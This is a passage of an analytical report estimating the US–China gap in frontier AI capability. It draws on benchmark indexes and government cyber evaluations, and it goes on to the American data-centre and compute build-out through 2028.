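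These are large jumps. Epoch AI's trend line, fitted to American records up to June, predicts about 168 for early November, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 164 to 174 for the next record. Fable 5.2 scored at the very top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend. The frontier rose 11.5 points from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, twice the usual pace. Epoch AI changed its statistical method between the two releases, but that moved scores by only about a point on average. Bogaart and colleagues call Fable 5.2's score "just one data point", and a period that begins and ends with Anthropic's best models isn't a neutral sample. Still, this is the best evidence on the index so far that the leaders may be pulling away.

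The two flagship models from Chinese labs in August both scored below K3, leaving the Chinese record unchanged. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 on August 2, and an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 155.2 on August 13. 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* ("Chinese models quiet for two months: did Kimi K3.1 Pro save face?"), describes top-ten lists made up almost entirely of American models. In that time, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, and Google, which many had written off, released Gemini 4 Argon in October. 佘 says that Chinese developers had released only fast, cheap models since late July, but this overlooks the two August flagships.

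If K3 had still been the best Chinese model on November 9, the Chinese lag that day would have been 8 to 9 months. GPT-5.4 Pro, the first American model to outscore K3, was then 8.2 months old, and GPT-5.3 Codex, the last one K3 had outscored, was 9.1 months old.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 24, Beijing time. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, describes it as a three-trillion-parameter version of K3 with further post-training. The ECI scores used here predate the model, so this comparison uses the Artificial Analysis index instead. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on that index, fourth in the world (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*) and ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which was then at most eight weeks old.

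The same release cut the gap between the best open-weight model and the best closed one from 12 points to 3, assuming Moonshot would publish the weights as promised. K3.1 Pro scored 55, so the best closed model was at about 58 and the previous best open model at about 46. Franzen names Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash among the models that K3.1 Pro passed, so DeepSeek's newest model probably scored no higher than the mid-forties. Fable 5 had scored 50 and GPT-5.6 Sol 47 after the tests changed in September. Unless the tests changed again, K3.1 Pro took Moonshot from below both models to clearly above them.

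That is a bigger gain than Moonshot usually gets from an intermediate release. Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 each improved on the previous model by two or three ECI points. But more than half of the index's weight is on coding and agentic work, where K3 was already strong, and Franzen reports that the largest improvements were in those tasks, so K3.1 Pro's ECI score could easily be less impressive.

The gap was three points for about two weeks. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index. By December 4, K3.1 Pro was 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The best open model had trailed by about as much before K3.1 Pro came out.

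Anthropic's ten-point lead on this index is expensive. Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task, O'Shei reports, while Artificial Analysis paid $2.11 per task for K3.1 Pro. Even allowing for profit margins, a more than twelvefold difference in cost suggests that part of the lead came from running the model for longer, which is easier for a company with plenty of chips. This report is about the highest capability available, and on that Fable 5.2 is well ahead, although a customer who cares about cost might reasonably call the two models close.

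### Points and months

A follower that stays the same number of months behind a leader will trail by more points if the leader speeds up. The frontier rose by about 6 ECI points a year before reasoning models appeared in September 2024, and it has risen by about 14 a year since. A seven-month lag equaled 3.5 points at the old rate and equals more than 8 at the new one.

Between 2025 and 2026, the best Chinese model's lag grew more in points than in months. From R1 to Kimi K2.5, it was on average 5.3 months and 5.5 points behind. From K2.5 to K3, it was 6.2 months and 9 points behind, an increase of about a sixth in months and almost two thirds in points. thezvi similarly writes that K3's gap is fewer months than before but "the months are denser now".

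A separate Epoch AI analysis found that open-weight models, most of the leading ones Chinese, trailed closed models by an average of four months and 8 points in the first part of 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points should take seven months. But the American frontier was moving faster at the time, gaining just over 8 points in the five months from October 2025 to March 2026. The one-point allowance for ties also tends to shorten Epoch AI's count of months.

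The gap in months is more useful for estimating how soon a dangerous capability will be available in an open model, or how long an American company can charge a premium for being first, while the gap in points is better for judging what the leader can do that the follower can't. Someone worried about cyberattacks might care about points this year and months the next, if defenders need time to prepare for the capability in question.

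The gap in points also gives an early indication of the future lag. From R1 to K3, the Chinese record rose by about 12 points a year. If K3 were still the Chinese record, China would at that pace reach Fable 5.2's score of 174 in December 2027, thirteen months after Anthropic and just over the threshold for a wide gap. K3.1 Pro shortens that projected lag by an amount that depends on its ECI score. If it is level with Fable 5, at about 162, the lag falls to a little under twelve months. If it scores 166, roughly what its Artificial Analysis score would suggest, the lag falls to seven or eight months.

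The forward-looking lag after Fable 5.2 is about 7 to 13 months, with a real chance of exceeding 12, which would have seemed unlikely a year earlier. This estimate assumes that Chinese progress continues at its recent pace, but it could speed up or slow down.

### The readings at the end of 2026

Estimates from the autumn look contradictory. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a figure from Mozilla, a longtime advocate of open software. EconoTimes cites the Progress Index, on which K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of an American model. In November Dan Wang put American labs six to nine months ahead, and Ahmed warned of a lag of up to nine.

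The sawtooth pattern in the lag explains most of the disagreement, and none of these estimates is absurd. A lag of three or four months is normal for a new Chinese flagship on a favorable index, but it reflects the best recent day. Nine months is close to the worst case. It is about what K3's score implies by late November if K3.1 Pro is given no credit or Chinese labs are expected to stall.

The ECI lag on December 5, 2026 depends on how much K3.1 Pro improved on K3:

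| K3.1 Pro's ECI score | First US model to score higher | Lag on December 5, 2026 (months) |
|---|---|---|
| No better than K3 (157.3) | GPT-5.4 Pro | 9.0 |
| 160 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 7.4 |
| 162 | Fable 5 | 5.9 |
| Above 162.5 | A model newer than Fable 5 | Less than 5.9 |

A typical Moonshot update would produce the result in the second row, and the Artificial Analysis results suggest the one in the fourth. A reasonable estimate of the gap is therefore three to seven and a half months, probably in the upper half of that range because Chinese models have trailed by more on the ECI than on the Artificial Analysis index. The upper half is close to the long-run average of seven months.

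The upper limit on the lag is more certain than the estimate. Even if K3.1 Pro were no improvement, K3 alone would keep the lag at nine months, or ten if the count starts from GPT-5.3 Codex. By the nine-month count, the lag would not reach twelve months until March 5, 2027, and only if no Chinese model had beaten GPT-5.4 Pro by then.

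## Where the lag is larger: hard, long and unpublished tasks

The indexes that put China three to seven and a half months behind rely heavily on well-known tests. If Chinese developers train towards those tests, or if the tests are too easy to separate the best models, the true gap could be longer. One way to check is to see how old the American models are that Chinese models match on unpublished tests, very hard tests and tasks that take hours.

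### The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields. Developers had no access to two of them. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished benchmark, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. The other was a non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a collection of abstract puzzles.

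CAISI combines the results much as the ECI does, but it fits individual questions rather than whole benchmarks and gives every question the same slope. On its published scale, a model that scores 200 points higher has three times the odds of success.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% |
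| PortBench (software) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
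| Overall rating | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

V4 Pro is 460 points below GPT-5.5, which means that GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. CAISI judged V4 Pro to be about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months old. In DeepSeek's own results, on benchmarks it had chosen, V4 Pro was level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only two months old.

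The table shows how DeepSeek could get that answer. On the last six benchmarks, V4 Pro averages 88%, slightly above Opus 4.6's 87%. On the first three, none of which DeepSeek's report featured, V4 Pro averages 41%, against 56% for Opus 4.6 and 76% for GPT-5.5. The results differ partly because scores on the six easier tests are already near the maximum, which leaves little room for a gap. But that should only shrink Opus 4.6's lead, and V4 Pro beats it on four of the six.

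An obvious objection is that CAISI isn't neutral. It is part of the Commerce Department, and NIST's announcement of an earlier evaluation, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, warned of risks to US national security. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and contrasts the widening gap CAISI reported with the Artificial Analysis index, on which the gap had stayed roughly constant.

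As precautions, CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results and reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA score to check that it was running the model properly. It also reported that V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, which a hostile evaluator would probably have left out. The weighting is more open to dispute. CAISI weights its five fields equally, so among the nine benchmarks listed, the three on which V4 Pro did worst carry half the weight. An evaluator who gave less weight to cybersecurity and puzzles would have rated V4 Pro higher.

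Still, Epoch AI has no stake in the Commerce Department's policies, and its index puts V4 Pro 8.5 months behind. That makes the eight-month figure credible for DeepSeek. But because the two estimates are so close, the eight-month figure isn't evidence that the ECI understates the gap. The steady gap on the Artificial Analysis index is weaker evidence, because that index has a ceiling.

### Short and long cybersecurity tasks

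The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested models on cybersecurity since 2023, using short and long tasks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier American models. The short tasks are 70 separate problems, and models get five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier.

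The long task has 32 steps on a simulated company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months old. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and had never led this field.

Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps in a row about 61% of the time, while one that gets each step right 97% of the time will do so only about 22% of the time. But this compounding can't by itself lengthen the lag in months. If long tasks were just short ones strung together, GLM-5.2 would still match Opus 4.6 on them, because two models that are equally reliable on each step are equally reliable over fifty. Instead it matches an older model, which suggests that it lacks something else, perhaps the ability to keep to a plan.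 UK AISI can't tell whether models stall for that reason or because they lack a particular skill, and it considers the long-task results weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

The institute also found that the overall lag had narrowed to 4–7 months, from 6–10 months for most of 2025. But the American models that GLM-5.2 matched came out before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps the institute had seen.

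Kimi K3's results were an early indication of how far Chinese labs were from repeating those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly less capable than the best American models. On ExploitBench, a public set of 41 tasks, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated network, K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed all 32 steps in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

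The testers switched off the American models' safeguards, so these comparisons measure what the models can do, not what customers can get from them. The difference of 44 percentage points also doesn't imply a long lag. The American models' scores had jumped only about three months before K3 came out, so a developer four or five months behind would have scored just as poorly.

### Research mathematics

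V4 Pro scores 96% and 97% on competition mathematics, which no longer separates the two countries' models, but much harder problems do. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes a set of 43 original problems, the hardest of which can take a specialist several days. Epoch AI has published two of them and scores models on the other 41. A model can run code while it works, but it gets credit only if its final answer is right.

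K3 solved 16 of 41 problems, about 39%, while the best American models scored close to 90%. With so few problems, K3's score could easily be off by ten points either way, but chance can't explain a gap of about fifty points.

scaling01 noted that K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro on FrontierMath, and that model was seven months old. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, which reproduces Epoch AI's results, gives 19.5% for GPT-5 Pro, a model from October 2025 that K3 clearly beats. That puts K3's lag in this kind of mathematics at roughly seven to nine months, compared with about five on the ECI.

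By October, GPT-6.1 Sol had scored 100% and Anthropic's Opus 5.5 had scored 95%. The best Chinese result was 46%, from Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. OpenAI has a conflict of interest because it paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems, but that can't explain why Anthropic's models do so well. Some US companies are also at least as far behind OpenAI and Anthropic as Alibaba is. Meta's best model also scored 46%, and xAI's Grok 4.6 scored 32%, less than K3.

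### Where K3 kept up

Chinese models don't necessarily look worse on unpublished tests. On AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis' private test of office work, K3 scored 1,543 points to Fable 5's 1,574, which means Fable 5 should win only about 54% of comparisons between them.

K3 also scored well above GPT-5.6 Sol (1,501) and Opus 4.8 (1,347), and 727 points above Kimi K2.6, Moonshot's model from April. According to Artificial Analysis' note on Kimi K3, the model's analytical quality matched Fable 5's, but its presentation was weaker. K3 took about two and a half times as long. The delay matters to customers, but the quality of the work was close to the frontier, and Moonshot can't have trained on the questions.

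K3 was the first Chinese model to top Arena's front-end coding ranking, according to The Decoder. People judge the web pages in that ranking partly on how they look, so it is a poor guide to engineering skill. But scaling01 also places K3 alongside Fable 5 at the frontier in writing fast code for AI chips, which is useful in AI research and does not depend on taste.

### The newest models

The data company Surge AI tests models on both everyday questions and long professional jobs, so the two can be compared using the same evaluator. In Surge AI's *DAYJOB* and the leaderboards published with it, K3 scores near the top on everyday questions, with 1,077 points against 1,099 for Fable 5 and 1,027 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On long finance assignments, K3 scores 5.5%, compared with 11.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 18.3% for Fable 5. On tax work, K3 scores zero, though the best American model scores only 10.8%.

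Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's October model, raised the finance score to 17%, almost matching Fable 5, which was released four and a half months earlier. American models have improved very quickly since Fable 5, and Opus 5.5 has 42.5%. On a test of judgment in software engineering, K3.1 Pro scored 16.7%, far below Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 50.6% but slightly above Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, both at 16.1%.

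GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is harder still. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, biology and AI research, and the top model scored only 12% at the benchmark's launch on November 1, 2026. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon was fifth with 10.9%, the best result from any company other than OpenAI and Anthropic, and another Gemini model was sixth with 10.1%. Every Chinese model therefore ranked seventh or lower, with at most about half the leader's score.

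Kan and colleagues chose fields in which the most capable models are worth paying for, which favors the companies that make them. But safety filters blocked some of the leading American models' attempts in biology, cybersecurity and alignment, so their scores would otherwise have been higher. Moonshot does much better on Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Leaderboard*, which covers real-world work tasks. Its K3.1 Pro has 1,856 points, and the leader, Opus 5.5, has 1,866.

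Raw scores exaggerate the difference between easy and hard tests, because a hard test that the leaders have just learned to do will show an enormous gap. Lags in months are easier to compare:

| Chinese model | Test | Lag on the test (months) | Lag on the ECI (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five fields | About 8 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 5 | 8.5 |
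| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, long cyber task | More than 7 | 8.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short cyber tasks | 4 | 6.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, long cyber task | Just under 7 | 6.9 |
| Kimi K3 | FrontierMath | 7 to 9 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Surge AI, long finance tasks | At least 4.5 | Not available |

Only FrontierMath clearly shows a longer lag than the ECI, by a few months. So the ECI may somewhat understate how far behind Chinese labs are on the hardest problems, but nothing here suggests a real lag of more than a year. The Artificial Analysis index, which put K3 less than two months behind, seems to greatly understate the lag in general capability.

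### Why Chinese models are uneven

K3's results don't fit the usual explanation for the larger lag, which is that Chinese models are tuned to public benchmarks. K3 did badly on ExploitBench, which is public, and very well on AA-Briefcase, which is private. If tuning were the main cause, the reverse would be expected. Tuning would still account for the contrast between DeepSeek's chosen tests and CAISI's, and scaling01 points out that visible tests of coding and agentic work are natural targets for reinforcement learning.

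Public benchmarks can make followers look closer to the leaders than they are, even if nobody games them. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) describe a cycle in which a leading lab develops a new kind of ability and other labs work out how to copy it, while developers improve their models on that era's benchmarks until the scores no longer separate them. An established benchmark therefore tends to measure something followers have had time to learn, while a new one is more likely to capture the leaders' latest advance. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues also find that open models have taken half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before, so a large gap on a new test may not last.

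Weaker pretraining is harder to rule out. In CAISI's table, GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, has almost the same profile as V4 Pro. Both do well on competition mathematics and science questions and poorly on PortBench and cybersecurity. This suggests that heavy reasoning training can bring a weaker base model to a high standard on familiar kinds of problems but not on less familiar ones. This explanation also fits Ryan Greenblatt's finding that K3's pretraining was about eight months behind.

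But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, while scaling01 infers from an industry executive's remark that Opus 4.8 has only around 1.5 trillion. If K3's pretraining was inferior, the reason is more likely to be the amount or quality of the data, or how well Moonshot used it, than the model's size. Size may still help explain a gap with Mythos Preview, which is rumored to have 10 trillion parameters.

Uneven specialisation fits K3's results best. Labs choose which skills to emphasise in post-training, and Moonshot seems to have chosen coding and office work. American models are uneven too: Gemini 4 Argon leads Surge AI's spreadsheet test with 38.3%, but scores less than a third of the top result in software judgment. The Decoder suggests that K3 is weak in cybersecurity because it learned from Claude's answers, which rarely include advanced attacks since Anthropic blocks them, but that wouldn't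 explain its weakness in mathematics.

The effect of American data centres on the lag depends on which explanation is right. A shortfall in pretraining could be expensive to fix and might grow as American training runs get bigger, whereas a lab can fix a neglected skill fairly quickly. Moonshot tripled its finance score in the three months between K3 and K3.1 Pro, with more post-training and a model that was only slightly larger.

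## The US clusters being built through 2028

The size of an American lab's training runs depends on its data centres. In September 2026 the largest that Epoch AI tracked, Colossus 2 in Memphis, had an estimated 946 megawatts of computing equipment running. Epoch AI now estimates that two American sites exceed a gigawatt, and developers plan to finish several of around two gigawatts during 2028.

### From a gigawatt to a training run

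Power is the usual measure of an AI data centre because outsiders can estimate it. Epoch AI's researchers estimate how much electricity the equipment inside can use by counting the cooling units in satellite photographs and calculating how much heat those units could remove. They check the result against permits and company filings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about one estimate in five is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4.

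The published figure is IT power, which covers servers and networking. Epoch AI assumes by default that cooling and other overheads add 20% at Google and Amazon sites and 40% elsewhere. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts of IT power but needs nearly 1,200 megawatts in total, so it exceeds a gigawatt only when overheads are included.

A site with one gigawatt of IT power can run about 460,000 GB200s, the Nvidia chips installed at Abilene and Colossus 2 in 2025. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) cites a SpaceX filing in which about 110,000 of these chips draw about 210 megawatts, or 1.91 kilowatts each, including the rest of the server. Adding Epoch AI's 14% for other IT equipment brings this to 2.18 kilowatts per chip.

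Each chip can do up to 5.0 × 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) per second in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision format that Epoch AI thinks most frontier training runs use. The whole site peaks at 2.3 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, equal to 1.16 million of Nvidia's older H100 chips (H100-equivalents).

No training run gets the peak speed out of its chips. They wait for data from memory and from each other, and one failure can hold up thousands of them. The share of the peak that a lab achieves is called utilisation, and DeepSeek published enough to work out its own. Dividing V3's training compute by its chip-hours gives 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, or about 17% of the H800's 8-bit peak. Nvidia designed the H800 for China with slower connections between chips, so American labs should do better. Suppose they achieve 30% and train for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds:

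training compute = chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

460,000 × 5.0 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million ≈ 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

That is about twelve times Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Grok 4. The same site could repeat V3's final training run in about 80 minutes. The 30% is a guess, but a different figure wouldn't change the result much. DeepSeek's 17% would give 3.4 × 10²⁷, and a very good 40% would give 8 × 10²⁷.

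Labs seldom use a whole site for one training run, which is a bigger reason for caution. Semafor reported in October 2025 that Anthropic used most of the chips in Project Rainier, its network of Amazon data centres in three states, to serve customers. It trained models on some of the chips in the evenings and paused training during the day, when customer demand rose.

A gigawatt will also power more compute in 2028 than it does now. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for compute every seven. This implies that compute per watt improves by about 40% a year. Epoch AI's projections for Hyperion, a Meta site due in 2028, come to about 2.3 million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, twice the figure in the example.

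### What is running and what is only planned

These are the five largest operating sites by IT power in Epoch AI's latest data:

| Site | Chip owner | Main users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
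| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026). Abilene has more compute than New Carlisle and uses less power because its Nvidia chips do more computation per watt. Huawei's site at Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the compute of Colossus 2.

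AI labs often use data centres they don't own. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, owns the world's largest AI data centre but shares it with the coding company Cursor and with Anthropic, whose models are much better than SpaceXAI's Grok. American compute can move towards the labs that use it best, so Grok's mediocre scores don't mean the chips are being wasted.

The largest planned sites are less certain:

| Site | Chip owner | Planned IT power (MW) | Expected completion | Already running |
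|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairwater Wisconsin | Microsoft | 2,263 | Mid-2028 | Part |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,925 | Early 2028 | 1,037 MW |
| Stargate New Mexico | Oracle | 1,750 | Late 2028 | None in spring 2026 |
| Hyperion, Louisiana | Meta | 1,632 | 2028 | None in spring 2026 |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,531 | Early 2027 | 1,246 MW |

Epoch AI lists a planned site only if construction has started and Epoch thinks the developer has a significant chance of finishing. Companies use looser criteria for their own totals. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had passed its target of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029, but most of that capacity was not yet running. Abilene had 206 megawatts of IT power running at the time, and Epoch AI's data from June show no compute at the other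 six US sites in OpenAI's Stargate program. OpenAI also uses Microsoft's data centres, but those are far too small to make up the difference.

Anthropic has a similar agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 gigawatt of which should be available by the end of 2026. In November SpaceX confirmed plans for an Arizona campus that would draw up to 6 gigawatts, according to Baxtel's *xAI*, a trade listing. The company had applied for a land-use authorization, so the campus is still far from being built.

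The computing capacity of the largest single site is unlikely to rise smoothly. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to be much bigger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, and then expected three sites to set new records within about three months: Google's Goodnight at 2.0 million H100-equivalents, a campus in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, at 3.5 million, and Hyperion at 3.7 million. Colossus 2 has grown since that forecast, but the record would still more than double around the end of 2027, after a year of fairly little growth.

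### Which models came from these sites

Abilene has the clearest history. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) dates the first land clearing to the end of May 2024. Oracle began delivering chips in June 2025, and the first building, with about 50,000 GB200s, was fully running by late September. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 at the site and released it on April 23, 2026, seven months after the first building was fully running and nearly 23 months after land clearing began.

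GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that it was OpenAI's largest training run, on more than 100,000 chips in Texas. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that the company had never used that many chips for one run before. Abilene's first two buildings hold about 100,000 GB200s in total, and they were the only ones operating there from late December until about late May. They very probably trained Astra, which would put the delay between late December and the model's release at a little over eight months. OpenAI held the model back for part of that time to do extra safety testing, after finding how good it was at hacking.

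The largest training run of 2026 with publicly known hardware needed a little over 0.2 gigawatts. With the same utilisation and duration as in the example, it would have used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Anthropic doesn't appear to have said where it trained Fable 5.2. New Carlisle had about 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, nearly three times as much as Abilene's first two buildings, so Fable 5.2 could have been trained on a much larger cluster than Astra was. But that cluster almost certainly wasn't a full gigawatt, because no single site had that much power in September, and OpenAI took seven or eight months from opening a building to releasing a model. A lab could have combined several sites for one run, though Epoch AI says this is still uncommon.

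People who expect compute to reopen the gap are therefore right that released models don't yet reflect gigawatt clusters, but their case is weaker for clusters just below that size. Colossus 1, xAI's earlier site, had 200,000 H100-equivalents in February 2025, nearly as many as Astra used a year and a half later, yet Grok 4 scored below GPT-5. Astra's ECI score was three or four points above Epoch AI's trend line for early September. That is a good result, equal to about three months of normal progress, but record scores are often that far from the line.

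If the delay stays at about eight months, Epoch AI's building dates give a rough timetable for models from larger clusters. The second-to-last column assumes that a lab uses the entire site for 100 days at 30% utilisation, so its figures are closer to upper limits than forecasts.

| Cluster | Ready | Compute compared with Astra's cluster | Possible training run (FLOP) | Model released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
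| Abilene, two buildings | December 2025 | 1 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | September 2026 (Astra) |
| Abilene, all eight buildings | November 2026 | 4 | 5 × 10²⁷ | Around July 2027 |
| Colossus 2, complete | February 2027 | 7 | 9 × 10²⁷ | Late 2027 |
| Hyperion | January 2028 | 15 | 1.9 × 10²⁸ | Around September 2028 |

OpenAI seems to be planning something like the second row. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026) reports Nvidia's chief executive as saying that 400,000 chips are due to come online for Astra's successor. The eight buildings at Abilene can together hold about that many. Summer 2027 is therefore a reasonable date for the first model trained on a cluster close to a gigawatt. Anthropic could have such a model sooner if it has devoted most of New Carlisle to training.

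### What the build costs

Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion, with $26 billion going to servers and networking and the rest to construction and land. At that price, the five largest planned sites would cost about $345 billion, including what their owners have already spent. SiliconANGLE reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang expects a gigawatt of AI infrastructure to cost $80 billion to $100 billion soon. His figure is for future equipment, most of which he hopes to sell, but if he is right, the 2028 sites will cost far more than $345 billion.

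Most of the money comes from a few large companies. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, 84% more than in 2024. Quartz (2026) cites projections of $600 billion to $700 billion for 2026, and the Carnegie Endowment's figure is about $670 billion. Not all of this is spent on AI, and little of it is spent directly on training frontier models. Even so, at Epoch AI's price per gigawatt, $650 billion would pay for about 17 gigawatts, more than the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at all 99 data centres in its database.

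Despite that spending, growth in compute has slowed. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Some signs point to a further slowdown, though customers may just be waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. The leading labs have grown faster than the market. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power rose about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, and its *Data Insights* puts growth in Anthropic's spending on compute at fourfold a year too.

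This weakens a common argument based on the size of the new sites. American models improved by 14 ECI points a year while the largest site was growing 3.3-fold a year. If compute drives that improvement, the labs may need clusters ten times as large by 2028 just to keep up the pace. Gigawatt sites would give the leaders a new advantage only if the growth rate changed on one side or the other.

### What could slow the build

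These clusters depend first on the supply of AI chips. Shortages of high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging limited chip production in 2025, but the supply of logic chips did not, according to a March 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Supply of some chips is growing quickly. Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice the second-quarter total and more than the computing power of all of Colossus 2. But the companies building large American clusters are all bidding for the same scarce memory, as are the buyers of any chips that Nvidia exports.

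Developers are getting around slow grid connections by generating their own electricity. Epoch AI reports that the campus the developer Vantage is building for OpenAI near Abilene will run on its own natural gas plant. xAI put the gas turbines for Colossus 2 just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there. Turbines need air-quality permits, though, so developers still have to wait for approval, and neighbours can challenge the permits.

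TechSpot describes local resistance over noise, water and strain on the power grid. OpenAI lists community support alongside power and land among the things a site needs, and it has begun donating to schools near its projects. It also says Abilene recirculates its cooling water and should use about as much each year as a medium-sized office building. That may address the complaint about water, but it doesn't reduce the noise or electricity bills.

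Money has not been the constraint so far, but it could become one. Epoch AI projected that capital spending at the four big cloud companies and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They would then have to draw on savings, borrow or sell shares to keep building at the same rate, and investors can change their minds in much less time than it takes to build a data centre. In a case study of Anthropic, Epoch AI concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. Anthropic's suppliers and investors evidently agree, since the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

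Most delays so far have lasted months. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI moved its estimate for the opening of Abilene's last two buildings from July to November 2026, after an Oracle post implied that the site was behind Epoch AI's estimates. Meta's Prometheus also seems to be late. In June, Epoch AI expected it to reach about 1.0 million H100-equivalents by October, but the latest figure is 770,000. The sites due in 2028 have more time to run into problems, and some were bare ground or unfinished shells in spring 2026. If Hyperion opened six months late, the first model to use all of it would probably not appear until 2029.

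## The chips China makes, buys and rents

Chinese labs get their compute from four places: Chinese factories, legal imports, smugglers, and data centres abroad that rent out chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter on Chinese technology, adds up what each had supplied before Nvidia's H200 sales to China in 2026:

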